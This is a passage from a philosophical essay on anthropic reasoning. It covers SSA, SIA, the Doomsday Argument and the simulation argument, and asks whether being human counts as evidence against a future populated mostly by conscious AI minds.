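A further difficulty is that forecasts of AI minds differ in how many observers they predict. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. When the lights come on, a man the machine created sees that his beard is black. A white beard would have proved heads, so a black one is evidence for tails. Under SSA, a black beard is certain after tails and has a probability of one half after heads, so the odds become 2 to 1 for tails.

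If the machine puts a rock in the other room instead of a white-bearded man, the shift disappears. Rocks can't wonder which room they are in, so the man learns nothing about the coin from finding that he isn't one. What he should believe depends on whether the other possible occupant belongs to his reference class, even though he knows he is not that occupant. By the same reasoning, being human is evidence against a future of mostly AI minds only if those minds belong to our reference class, and Bostrom lists superintelligent computers among the borderline cases.

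### The Doomsday Argument

The reasoning about AI minds descends from the Doomsday Argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised in the early 1980s and Leslie first published in 1989. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, Carter (2007) traces the underlying principle to a mistake by the physicist Paul Dirac, who had treated the present as a random moment in the history of the universe. Carter objected that some periods contain far more observers than others, so each period should be weighted by its number of "individuals comparable with ourselves". When Carter applied this to population, it implied that future people are unlikely to greatly outnumber those who have already lived.

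*Anthropic Bias* gives a numerical version of the argument. Bostrom puts the birth rank of people alive at the start of this century, their place in the order of all human births, at about 60 billion. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person who treats herself as a random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of any particular rank if the smaller total is correct, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if the larger one is. Learning her rank therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the smaller total. If she began with 5 per cent confidence in it, she ends with about 98 per cent.

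The name "doomsday" is slightly misleading because, as Carter points out, a long, gentle decline in population would also keep the total small. Leslie stresses that the argument only changes probabilities. Someone with strong enough reasons to expect a long future can still expect one after accounting for the argument, and people can improve their chances by reducing the risks.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that leaves out the starting odds. With 60 billion births so far, it gives a 95 per cent chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come. Bostrom rejects it because forecasters nearly always know something else that matters. A terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't use its age to predict how long it will last. Similarly, the starting odds in a forecast about AI should reflect evidence about chips, software and demand.

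### Being early and being human

The Doomsday Argument starts from an observer's birth rank ("I am early"), but the argument about AI can start from what kind of observer one is ("I am human"). The table shows how probable each fact is for a random observer in four imaginary futures, if humans and AI observers share a reference class.

| Observers who ever live | Chance of being human | Chance of being among the first 100 billion humans |
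|---|---|---|
| 100 billion humans | 1 | 1 |
| 100 trillion humans | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 billion humans and 100 trillion AIs | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 100 trillion humans and 100 trillion AIs | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

The argument from kind does not count against a long human future without AI observers, since everyone in it is human, but the argument from birth rank counts heavily against it. When there are only 100 billion humans, being human and being early have the same probability because every human is also early, so using both facts would count the same evidence twice.

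The two arguments use the same reasoning. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) explains that the Doomsday Argument relies on SSA with a broad reference class, which gives each position among *N* total observers a probability of 1/*N*, whether it is at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

Someone whose reference class contains only humans can't conclude anything about AI from either argument. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) compares this to geography. A person born at 56 degrees north can take the number of people born further south in Scotland, Europe or the whole world, and use it to estimate how many in the same group were born further north. The estimates differ but don't conflict, because each is about a different group. Likewise, birth rank among humans is evidence about the number of humans, but not about how many AI minds will exist alongside or after them.

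### One hundred trillion AI observers

Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the human future, 100 billion humans exist in all of history and no AI is ever an observer. In the AI future, the same 100 billion humans exist, along with 100 trillion AI observers. A woman considers the two futures equally likely before taking into account that she is human, and she includes humans and AI observers in one reference class.

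In the human future, a random observer is certain to be human. In the AI future, the probability is

100 billion ÷ (100 billion + 100 trillion) = 1/1,001

Learning that she is human therefore shifts her odds from even to 1,001 to 1 in favour of the human future. Her confidence in the AI future falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Being human can be evidence for her even though she has always known it. When people make the similar objection that they always knew their birth rank, Bostrom replies that what matters is whether they have fully taken the evidence into account, not when they got it. If she imagines not yet knowing whether she is human or an AI, then discovering that she was an AI would have proved that the AI future happens, so discovering that she is human has to count against it.

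Her conclusion depends heavily on her starting odds. If she was 99 per cent confident of the AI future, she ends with odds of about 10 to 1 against it, but if she was 99.9 per cent confident, she ends up roughly undecided.

The number of AI observers matters just as much, and it should be compared with all the humans who ever live, not just the eight billion alive today. Shiller's mean projection for 2050 is about 12 billion digital minds. If all of them were observers and no more followed, 89 per cent of all observers would be human, and even odds would shift only to 1.12 to 1. With Shiller's upper estimate of 91 billion, they would shift to 1.9 to 1. But if every instance counts as a separate observer, the total can grow very quickly. At 7.9 billion instances a year, the hypothetical data centre would take nearly 13,000 years to start 100 trillion, but 13,000 such centres would take only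 one year.

Counting each short-lived instance as equal to a person with a whole lifetime seems wrong, and Bostrom's stronger version of SSA avoids this. Under that version, people should treat their present observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience, as a random one among all observer-moments. Longer lives then count for more, as do faster minds if they have more moments per second. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* gives the example of a humanity that becomes immortal and stops having children. No new observers would appear, although most experience would still lie ahead.

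In the worked example, this change of unit can reduce the odds from about 1,000 to 1 to nearly even. Suppose each of the 100 trillion AI observers is an instance that lasts half an hour, and each human is awake for an average of 175,000 hours, or 30 years of 16-hour days. Humans then have 350 times as many hours of experience as the AIs, so being human is unsurprising and the odds hardly move from 1 to 1. If the instances think 50 times as fast, the odds shift to 1.14 to 1.

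### Why humans aren't ants

With a wide reference class, being human could be surprising even without AI. If many animals are conscious, they already vastly outnumber humans, so a random conscious being should expect to be an insect or a worm.

In *Ants are not Conscious*, Standish (2008) concludes that most animals are not conscious. Small animals far outnumber large ones. Standish calculates that if all animals down to the smallest worms were conscious, a random one would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of weighing more than 10 kilograms, as humans do. This makes Standish 99.7 per cent confident that consciousness doesn't extend down to nematode worms, and 99 per cent confident that it doesn't extend down to ants. Standish is only 90 per cent confident that not all mammals are conscious, and considers this too weak to rule out the possibility that they all are.

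The same reasoning gives only weak support to the conclusion that people in China are not conscious, even though China has about 50 times as many people as Standish's native Australia. About 80 per cent of humanity isn't Chinese, so not being Chinese shifts the odds by a factor of just 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), which is negligible next to all the other evidence that Chinese people are conscious. In the worked example, being human shifts the odds by a factor of 1,001, and there is far less independent evidence about whether AI systems will be conscious.

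### Pereira's argument

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that many animals are probably conscious and changes the sampling rule instead. Pereira weights each observer-moment in proportion to the size of the mind that has it, so a human moment counts for much more than a mouse's. Pereira compares this to the surface of the Earth, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

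The rule makes humans typical only if their minds are large enough. If there were 100,000 other conscious animals for every human, the average human mind would have to be 100,000 times as large as theirs for humans to have half of all experience. Pereira suggests measuring size with something like Φ, integrated information theory's measure of how conscious a system is, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether human minds are large enough.

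The argument itself concerns AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. It has three premises:

1. If anyone creates one such AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will have most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. According to the size-weighted rule, they probably don't have most of it.

Pereira concludes that we will probably not create one.

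The first premise could fail if there were only one superintelligent AI that kept growing, but Pereira thinks this AI would dominate just as much as many AIs would. It could also fail if future computers mostly ran simulated worlds full of human-level minds, because human-like experience would then be common. Pereira replies that a computer can't simulate a world as complex as its own at full speed, so each level of simulation should contain fewer minds than the one above. But a simulation can save computing power by modeling mainly the people and leaving out most physical detail. Pereira accepts this but answers that such people would probably live in a sparse world unlike ours. That answer is weak, because a simulation needs only as much detail as its inhabitants notice.

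The second premise requires superintelligent AI to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle denies that any digital computer can be conscious. He compares a computer to a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Pereira responds that single neurons don't understand anything either, yet the brain they make up is conscious. Searle accepts that the brain is a kind of machine, so on his view people could build a conscious AI by copying how the brain works. But if developers keep using digital computers and Searle is right, their superintelligent AIs will have no experiences, and humans will be as typical as before.

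The argument depends most on its third premise, which in turn depends on the size-weighted rule. Pereira offers one independent reason for the rule, which is that without it, an animal with the faintest trace of consciousness would count as much as a person, while one with slightly less would count for nothing. But Pereira needs the rule mainly because humans would otherwise be highly untypical, and then uses the typicality of humans as evidence about AI. A critic could just as well take the abundance of animals as a sign that humans are not typical, which would undermine the argument because it assumes that they are.

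The rule gives larger minds more weight, so even one enormous AI mind could be enough to make humans untypical. Assuming that the future will contain only a few such minds therefore doesn't avoid the problem, as it would if every mind counted equally.

Pereira does not put a number on the conclusion or say what would prevent superintelligence. Humanity could destroy itself first, or the technology could be harder to build than people expect. Pereira adds that human-level AI also becomes somewhat less likely, because an unknown barrier to superintelligence might lie below the human level. The chance of human-level AI could still be over 50 per cent.

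Pereira's reference class includes conscious beings everywhere in the universe, which weakens the argument when it is applied to Earth alone. Suppose other civilisations contain 100 quadrillion observers whatever happens here. Adding 100 trillion AIs on Earth would increase the total by only 0.1 per cent, and being human would shift even odds to just 1.001 to 1 against them. Bostrom made the underlying point about the Doomsday Argument, which in its simple form works only if there are no "outsiders", meaning observers who exist whichever hypothesis is true. Pereira's conclusion therefore covers all civilisations and implies that few of them produce AI minds that dominate. That would still be a reason to doubt that ours will, but direct evidence about our own technology could outweigh it.

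### Four other ways to be unsurprised

Learning that one is human is evidence against a future with vast numbers of AI observers, but it doesn't show what would prevent that future. In the table, each of the five futures has 100 billion humans and a starting probability of 20 per cent. The numbers of AI observers are made up for illustration.

| Future | AI observers | Chance of being human | New probability |
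|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 0 | 1 | 28.6% |
| AI minds stay few | 1 billion | 0.99 | 28.4% |
| AI minds multiply but soon die out | 100 billion | 0.5 | 14.3% |
| AI spreads everywhere but isn't conscious | 0 | 1 | 28.6% |
| Conscious AI spreads everywhere | 100 trillion | 1 in 1,001 | 0.03% |

The three futures with few or no AI observers gain all the probability that the other two lose. Being human is almost no evidence for any one of those three over the others, but it favours each of them over the brief boom by about 2 to 1. Judging whether AI minds will be rare, short-lived, unconscious or never built requires other evidence.

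*The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the fourth future. It assumes that people build transformative AI, that they fail to align it with human interests, and that consciousness would become more prominent as AI minds grew more capable or more numerous. Observers should then expect to be AIs. Since we are not, the minds that fill the future are probably not conscious in the relevant sense. One commenter uses much larger numbers, with 10^11 humans and either 10^50 conscious AIs or none. Under SSA, being human then favours unconscious AI by about 10^39 to 1.

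The post calls the idea a musing and leans most towards the view that such reasoning is a poor way to predict a civilisation's future from the inside. It also mentions other possibilities, including that humans survive alongside AI minds or that AI consciousness is concentrated in a few large minds. Even so, the idea is a serious rival to Pereira's conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will spread everywhere and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it will be conscious. Once she accounts for being human, the probability that AI doesn't spread rises only from 10 to 18 per cent, while the probability that it spreads without being conscious rises from 45 to 82 per cent.

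For her, the argument is mostly about consciousness and should hardly change how capable she expects AI to become or how many agents she expects people to run. Someone convinced that any superintelligent AI would be conscious has to adjust other estimates instead, and ends up much closer to Pereira's view.

### Premises that every version needs

All these arguments, whether they count minds, moments or amounts of experience, rely on the same assumptions:

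- People should reason as if they were random observers even when the hypotheses disagree about how many observers exist. Some refuse to assign any probability to having been someone else. Carter calls this refusal logically permissible but useless for prediction.
- Humans and AI minds belong to the same reference class. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* raises the possibility that even our own descendants might fall outside it once they had computers implanted in their brains.
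- The AI minds in the doubtful future have experiences.
- They greatly exceed humans in whatever unit the sampling rule uses.
- Observers elsewhere are not so numerous that the AI minds on Earth make little difference to the total.
- Existing at all isn't evidence that many observers exist, which the rival self-indication assumption denies.

Doubt about the rules of reasoning makes the result much weaker than the thousand-to-one figure. If the woman in the worked example is only 50 per cent confident in those rules, and thinks that being human is no evidence about the AI future if they are wrong, her confidence in that future falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The odds against it are then 3 to 1. Even if she is 90 per cent confident in the rules, the odds are only about 19 to 1.

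## The main replies to the argument from being human

Critics have attacked nearly every premise of the argument from being human. Their replies are easiest to compare using one example, in which the human future has 100 billion human observers and the AI future adds 100 trillion AI observers. A woman who starts with even odds, treats herself as a random observer and takes being human as evidence ends at 1,001 to 1 against the AI future.

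### Leaving AI agents out of the reference class

If the reference class contains only humans, she was certain to be human in both futures, and her odds stay even.

The best reason for leaving AI agents out of the reference class is that they may have no experiences, and so not be observers. But whether they have experiences is a question of fact, and someone who is unsure of the answer can't simply leave them out. She has to give some probability to a future of conscious AI minds, and her being human is evidence against that future.

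Another reason is that she knows she is human, so she could never have turned out to be an AI. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows how much depends on accepting this. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten humans in separate rooms however it lands, and if it lands tails, he also puts chimpanzees in another 990 rooms. One of the humans wonders how the coin fell. If chimpanzees belong to her reference class, she should be 99 per cent confident of heads. If they don't, perhaps because they can't follow a philosophical argument, she should be 50 per cent confident. She would have to study the minds of chimpanzees to estimate the result of a coin toss, although she already knows she isn't a chimpanzee. Olum takes this as a reason to distrust the whole method.

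Excluding AI agents because one isn't an AI also leads to disagreements that more information can't settle. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal tests rules of reasoning by imagining companions who share all their information, and he considers a rule flawed if it makes them disagree.

Suppose there are 100 humans, each with a conscious AI assistant. Two theories start with even odds. On the first, those assistants are the only AI observers, while on the second there are 99,900 more who work without a human. A human whose reference class contains only humans learns nothing from having an assistant, because every human has one on both theories. An assistant whose reference class contains only AIs does learn something from having a human partner, since this was certain on the first theory but had a chance of 1 in 1,000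 on the second. The assistant therefore favours the first theory by 1,000 to 1, and the two can still disagree after telling each other everything they know. If both use a reference class that contains humans and AIs, they agree on odds of about 500 to 1 for the first theory.

A human who reasons as a random observer therefore can't exclude the conscious AIs she talks to merely because she isn't one of them. But the same reasoning also supports solipsism, the belief that nobody else is conscious, as the astronomer Brian Lacki points out in *The Noonday Argument*. Suppose someone gives solipsism a chance of one in a billion. If about 100 billion people have been conscious, the chance of being this particular person is 1 in 100 billion, but if solipsism is true, the chance is 1. By this reasoning, the person should be 99 per cent confident that solipsism is true. Restricting the class to humans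 doesn't help, because the other observers in this example are all human.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing starting odds, on which reasonable people can differ. Neal rejects the comparison because starting odds express beliefs about the world, while a reference class expresses, if anything, an ethical judgement. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that "observer" refers to a definite set of things. He asks whether it includes a computer program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other.

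Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the calculation does not depend on observers. Burock replaces the people in Leslie's emerald example with green balls from a group of three and a group of 5,000. Someone who finds one of the balls beside her, with no idea how it got there, will give the same probability, 5,000 in 5,003, that it came from the larger group. The difficulty in both cases is that the selection method is unspecified, and statisticians know that the method can matter a great deal. For example, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is a half, a third or a quarter, depending on how one draws the chord.

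The figure of 1,001 to 1 depends on the choice of reference class, and nobody has a good rule for making that choice. This doesn't show that a class of humans and AIs is wrong, but a critic who excludes AI agents on the grounds that they lack experiences at least has a reason that evidence could support.

### Counting one's own existence as evidence

Another reply is to keep AI observers in the reference class and add a second rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, one's own existence is evidence that many observers exist, so one should multiply the odds of each hypothesis by the number of observers in it. Dennis Dieks first discussed the idea, and Olum defends it as an answer to the Doomsday Argument.

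The table applies it to the two futures.

| Step | Human future | AI future |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by the number of observers | 100 billion | 100.1 trillion |
| Multiply by the chance of being human | 1 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Final weight | 100 billion | 100 billion |

The woman's existence moves the odds to 1,001 to 1 in favour of the AI future, and her being human moves them back to even. The two shifts cancel exactly however many AI observers there are, because the first multiplies the odds by the same factor that the second divides them by. If she had started out 99 per cent confident of the AI future for ordinary reasons, she would still be 99 per cent confident.

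Only the number of humans in each future then affects her answer. If the AI future had ten times as many humans, perhaps because AI made them richer and safer, she would favor it by ten to one. That advantage disappears when she also considers that she is among the first 100 billion humans. Neal shows that under SIA her reference class doesn't affect the answer either, as long as it includes everyone who could have made her observations, so the human and the AI assistant would agree despite using different classes.

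Whether SIA is legitimate depends on whether a person exists by chance or was guaranteed to exist. Olum compares two experiments in which a coin toss decides whether ten or a thousand subjects go into numbered rooms. In the first, the experimenter draws the subjects at random from a large pool. A person who finds herself in a room should be 99 per cent confident that there are a thousand subjects, because she was 100 times more likely to be chosen if there were. If she then learns that her room is one of the first ten, her confidence should return to 50 per cent. In the second experiment, the experimenter has promised her a place however the coin lands. She therefore learns nothing about the toss from being in a room, and if she finds that her room is one of the first ten, she should be 99 per cent confident that there are only ten subjects.

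Olum thinks existence is like being drawn from the pool. The second experiment treats one subject differently from the rest, and nobody has reason to think the universe was bound to include them in particular. Rejecting SIA also makes the probability of tails jump oddly. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer. If heads creates nobody, anyone who exists can be certain of tails. If heads creates one person, the probability of tails without SIA falls to a half.

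Burock supports the opposite answer with an example about wolves. A forest contains either a pack of five or a pack of ten, with equal probability, and a guide is certain to show the visitor a wolf, so seeing one doesn't make the larger pack more likely. If both packs lived in the forest and the visitor spotted a wolf at random, the wolf would come from the larger pack two times in three. SIA uses this second calculation, although only one of the two futures will be real. But the wolf example works because the guide guaranteed a sighting, just as the experimenter in Olum's second case guaranteed a place. The dispute is about whether anything guaranteed one's own existence.

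Without SIA, people would also seem to gain strange powers. Olum imagines a nearby star with a 90 per cent chance of exploding. The explosion would do great damage but not kill everyone, and people resolve to colonise space if and only if it happens. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, someone who treats herself as a random human should put the chance of an explosion below 1 per cent. A firm promise to create trillions of conscious AI agents after the explosion would have the same effect. The promise would even lower the probability that the star had already exploded but its light had not yet arrived.

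In *IS MANY LIKELIER THAN FEW?*, Ćirković replies that influence on the past is contradictory only when the later event can prevent its own cause, which can't happen here. This reply shows that the result is consistent but does little to make it believable.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a story by Bostrom. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The evidence favours neither, so the physicists prepare a simple experiment. A presumptuous philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger theory a trillion times more probable. If they ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the smaller theory, the philosopher would hardly change his mind, because, as Neal explains,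 the chance that someone botched or faked the experiment is much greater than one in a trillion.

Being human doesn't cancel the effect here, because the larger theory predicts more observers of every kind, including more just like the philosopher.

Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's conclusion. If everyone agreed that some universes were a trillion times larger than others and that all of them existed, a random observer would almost certainly live in a large one. Olum thinks we should treat rival theories the same way. But he also considers making a theory's starting probability smaller in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. This would cancel the advantage that larger universes get from having more observers, so the physicists would still need their experiment.

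Olum sees why some such correction is necessary. A crank might claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". Under SIA, we should believe this claim unless its prior probability was below 1 in 10^(10^100). Ćirković objects that nobody is that certain of anything, including that ghosts don't exist or that the Earth goes round the Sun. He adds that SIA makes any theory with infinitely many observers infinitely more probable than every finite one, before anyone considers astronomical evidence.

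Ćirković also argues that scenarios with more observers are often less plausible, since thinking takes energy and a planetary system can't support 10^99 observers. This objection is weaker than the problem of infinity, because SIA applies only when other things are equal, and the laws of thermodynamics already make so many observers improbable.

Ćirković concludes that the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) has little to recommend it apart from cancelling the Doomsday Argument, and reports that even Dieks has strong reservations about it. Dieks prefers to say that knowing when one lives changes the starting odds by just enough to cancel the Doomsday shift, but Ćirković considers this SIA in another form.

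Neal thinks the philosopher is right if the theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it. If they disagree about the size itself, he thinks the story is too far from anything we understand to settle the matter. Forecasts about AI on Earth don't involve universes of different sizes, so someone could use SIA for them and stay undecided about cosmology. But they would have to explain why a correct rule should stop working when the numbers get large.

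Lacki objects that nobody starts out overwhelmingly confident in a galaxy full of descendants and then drops to even odds on learning what year it is. He adds that the Doomsday Argument is just as presumptuous in the other direction, because it also leads to near certainty about distant places and times that nobody has observed.

### Conditioning on everything one knows

Neal gets the same answer for the two futures without using SIA or a reference class. His method, full non-indexical conditioning, is to use all of one's evidence, including every memory, but to state it without the word "I". One then asks how probable each theory makes it that somebody with exactly these memories exists.

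He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely at first. Each subject sits alone, tosses a coin three times and records the result. One of them records heads, tails, tails. If she uses only the fact that somebody recorded this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5 to 6.9 per cent. That seems wrong, because she was bound to record some sequence, and the particular one shouldn't matter.

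The oddity disappears when she takes into account everything else she knows, such as her age, her school and her taste in music. The chance that any one subject matches her in every detail is tiny, so the chance that at least one does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability that there were 20 subjects becomes 9.5 per cent (20 in 210), whatever the sequence of tosses. An ordinary calculation gives the same figure if it includes the chance that she in particular would be recruited.

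The method works the same way for the two futures. Suppose the chance that a given human has the woman's exact memories is a tiny number ε. The chance that somebody has them is about 100 billion × ε in the human future. It is the same in the AI future, because an AI agent that knows it is an AI doesn't remember a human childhood. Her odds stay even, and she doesn't have to decide whether AI agents are observers, because neither a factory robot with no experiences nor a conscious digital researcher has her memories.

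Tomasik similarly explains why birth rank gives no evidence about the future under this method. The chance that someone with certain traits is the 12th person ever born is about the same whether 15 people or 15 million live in total.

The method fails if the universe is large enough. In a vast or infinite universe, somebody somewhere almost certainly has the woman's exact memories, if only because random motions of matter briefly assembled a brain containing them. Every theory then gives her evidence a probability of about 1, so no observation can help her choose between them. Neal avoids this by considering only universes too small to contain such duplicates, and warns against trusting thought experiments that rely on fantastic assumptions. Tomasik is unconvinced, partly because the method favours larger universes, where her memories are more likely to occur somewhere, and so favours the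 theories under which it fails.

Neal also combines his method with the fact that we see no extraterrestrials, and becomes somewhat more pessimistic about humanity's prospects, though less so than the Doomsday Argument would make him. The method favours theories on which species like ours arise often. If they do and none has visibly filled the galaxy, few species spread that far. This counts against AI populations that spread between the stars, but much less against billions of agents in data centres on Earth.

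### Noonday and the fine-grained reply

*The Noonday Argument* takes its title from a parody in which a student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher replies that Copernicus taught us not to put ourselves at the centre of things, so we must not be in the middle of history. Since 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or countless trillions.

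The teacher's arithmetic is as sound as Gott's, and one could use the same method to exclude a narrow range around any point in history. But the parody doesn't weaken the argument from being human, because that argument doesn't exclude any special position.

Lacki answers that argument with a separate method he calls fine-graining. He distinguishes physical facts, such as "a participant woke up on Monday", from facts about one's own position, such as "today is Monday". Under this method, only physical facts can change the odds between theories about the world. Facts about position tell a person where she is in the world each theory describes.

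The method is to split each theory into detailed versions that specify who observes what, then cross out the versions that conflict with the observations. Suppose 100 people at a conference each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. The urn contains either one ball or ten. One of them, Mary, draws ball 1. Knowing that somebody drew ball 1 is useless to her, because with 100 draws it was nearly certain either way. But if every version lists each person's draw by name, the ten-ball theory has 10^100 versions, and Mary draws ball 1 in only a tenth of them. The odds become 10 to 1 for the urn with one ball, which is the usual answer, without Mary having to think of herself as a random participant.

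The same procedure gives a different result when applied to the two futures. A woman who remembers the early 21st century could not have been born in the Stone Age or been an AI agent in the year 3000. If she exists at all, she exists now, as a human. She therefore appears in the same share of the detailed versions of each future, however many AI observers come later. Crossing out the versions without her leaves her odds on the two futures even.

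Lacki uses the example of conscious fish to explain how people differ from balls. Suppose there are eight billion humans and 800 billion fish. If finding oneself human were like drawing a ball, then if the fish hypothesis were true, only 80 million of the humans would be conscious, along with 7.92 billion fish. That is absurd, because a conscious fish doesn't take away a human's consciousness. Similarly, an AI mind doesn't take a human's place in our example, where the same 100 billion humans exist in both futures.

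The strongest objection is that the method breaks an ordinary rule of probability. If the woman had forgotten whether she was human or an AI, learning that she was an AI would make her certain of the AI future, so learning that she was human should lower her confidence in it. But fine-graining leaves her confidence at 50 per cent. SIA avoids this problem because it starts her confidence at over 99.9 per cent. Lacki concedes that his method isn't strictly Bayesian. He could add that nobody is in this woman's position, since the memories a person reasons with already show what she is.

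Lacki also describes a case that the method handles badly. A sleeper will wake either on one day, which may be Monday or Tuesday, or on both days with her memory erased in between. The one-day and two-day versions are equally likely at first. If she is told that it is Monday, the method makes her favour the two-day version by 2 to 1, because half of the one-day cases have no Monday waking. Being told that it is Tuesday would have the same effect. Lacki thinks this resembles attempts to reason about minds unlike ours when we know almost nothing about them, and he leaves it as an open problem.

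### Futures full of simulated humans

The remaining reply accepts the rule of the random observer but denies that seeming to be human would be rare. A civilisation that can run 100 trillion AI minds could also simulate people who believe they are living in our time. If it ran enough of these simulations, seeming to be human would not be unusual, even if most observers were AIs.

Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, gives a way to estimate how common such people are. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of such histories that each survivor runs. If a simulated history has about as many people as a real one, the share of all people with human experiences who are simulated is

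*fN* ÷ (*fN* + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred survives and each survivor runs a million histories, *fN* is 10,000, and 99.99 per cent of these people are simulated. The share is small only if *fN* is small. At least one of three things must therefore be true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost none of the survivors choose to run them in large numbers.
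3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, so we probably are too.

The argument assumes that a simulated person can be conscious. It spreads probability only over people who can't tell from their experience whether they are simulated, so it doesn't need a reference class that contains every kind of observer.

A future of mostly AI minds assumes enormous computing power, so only the second and third alternatives remain. If the second is true, the AI future contains few simulated humans, and being human is as surprising as before. The reply works only if the third is true and simulated humans are numerous compared with other AI minds. Adding ten simulated histories of 100 billion people to the AI future reduces the odds against that future from 1,001 to 1 to 92 to 1. A hundred histories reduce them to 11 to 1, and a thousand to 2 to 1.

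It is hard to say whether anyone would run that many simulations. The simulants in Shiller's forecasts support this reply only if they don't know they are simulated, because otherwise they can tell themselves apart from us. Lacki extends the idea to any technology that could convince people they live in our time, including virtual reality and controlled dreams. He sets this possibility aside for his own argument and assumes that our apparent place in history is real.

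The reply also gives anyone who uses it a reason to doubt their evidence about the real world. In an AI future with a thousand simulated histories, the woman has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being one of the original humans, so she would almost certainly be a digital mind. What she knows about chips, data centres and demand would then describe a simulated world, and might be a poor guide to the real one.

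Simulations also break the cancellation under SIA. The cancellation worked because the 100 trillion AI observers knew they weren't human, so once she learned that she was human, she could rule out being any of them. A thousand simulated histories add 100 trillion people whom she can't rule out being, so SIA favours the AI future by 1,001 to 1. Neal's method gives much the same result if the simulated lives differ in their details, because each is another chance for her exact memories to occur. If the simulations only replay the original lives, her memories are no more likely to exist than before, and Neal's method leaves her odds even. Someone who adopts SIA to avoid a strong conclusion against AI minds may therefore reach an equally strong one in their favour.

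### The odds on each view

The table gives the woman's final odds if she starts with even odds between the human future and the AI future. In the rows with simulations, the AI future also contains a thousand simulated human histories.

| View | Odds after she considers that she is human | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random observer, humans and AIs in one class | 1,001 to 1 against the AI future | The same reasoning supports solipsism |
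| Random observer, humans only | Even | Humans and conscious AIs with the same information disagree |
| AI agents have no experiences | Even, with the AI future taken as one of many unconscious agents | Nobody knows whether it is true |
| SIA | Even | The presumptuous philosopher |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | Even | No evidence counts in a very large universe |
| Fine-graining | Even | Breaks an ordinary rule of probability |
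| Random observer, with simulations | 2 to 1 against the AI future | She is probably simulated if the AI future is real |
| SIA, with simulations | 1,001 to 1 for the AI future | The presumptuous philosopher, now about AI |

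## Whether reasoning from one's own existence can be tested

Given the same evidence, the odds against a future of mostly AI minds are 1,001 to 1 on some views and even on others. Forecasters normally settle such disagreements by comparing their records over many forecasts. But each person is born only once, so she has only one observation of whether she turns out to be human.

Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the 100 trillion AI observers do arrive. Someone who treated herself as a random observer gave this a chance of 1 in 1,002, and someone who kept even odds gave it one half. The second forecast looks better, since it gave about 500 times as much probability to what happened. A defender of the first can reply that 99.9 per cent of observers in that future are AIs, who can tell which future they live in, and that the random-observer rule was bound to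 mislead the few humans, so whether the rule failed depends on whose forecasts are counted.

### One human, or one human and 999 AIs

In a simplified version of the problem, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one human if the coin lands heads, and one human and 999 AI observers if it lands tails. Everyone knows this setup and whether they are human or AI, so any AI can be certain the coin landed tails. The human has to estimate the probability of heads.

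Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), her chance of being human, as a random observer, is 1 after heads and 1/1,000 after tails, so

probability of heads = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/1,000) = 1,000/1,001

Suppose an experimenter runs the machine two million times and gets heads in exactly half of the runs. The table shows which humans she meets, depending on how she looks for them.

| What the experimenter does | Humans from heads | Humans from tails | Share from heads |
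|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each run in turn and picks one observer from it | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000/1,001 |
| Interviews every human | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/2 |
| Picks one in a thousand of all observers, from all runs together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2 |

SSA matches the first row. Adding the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats one's existence as evidence that there are many observers, matches the last row. Each answer is perfectly calibrated for its own way of picking people.

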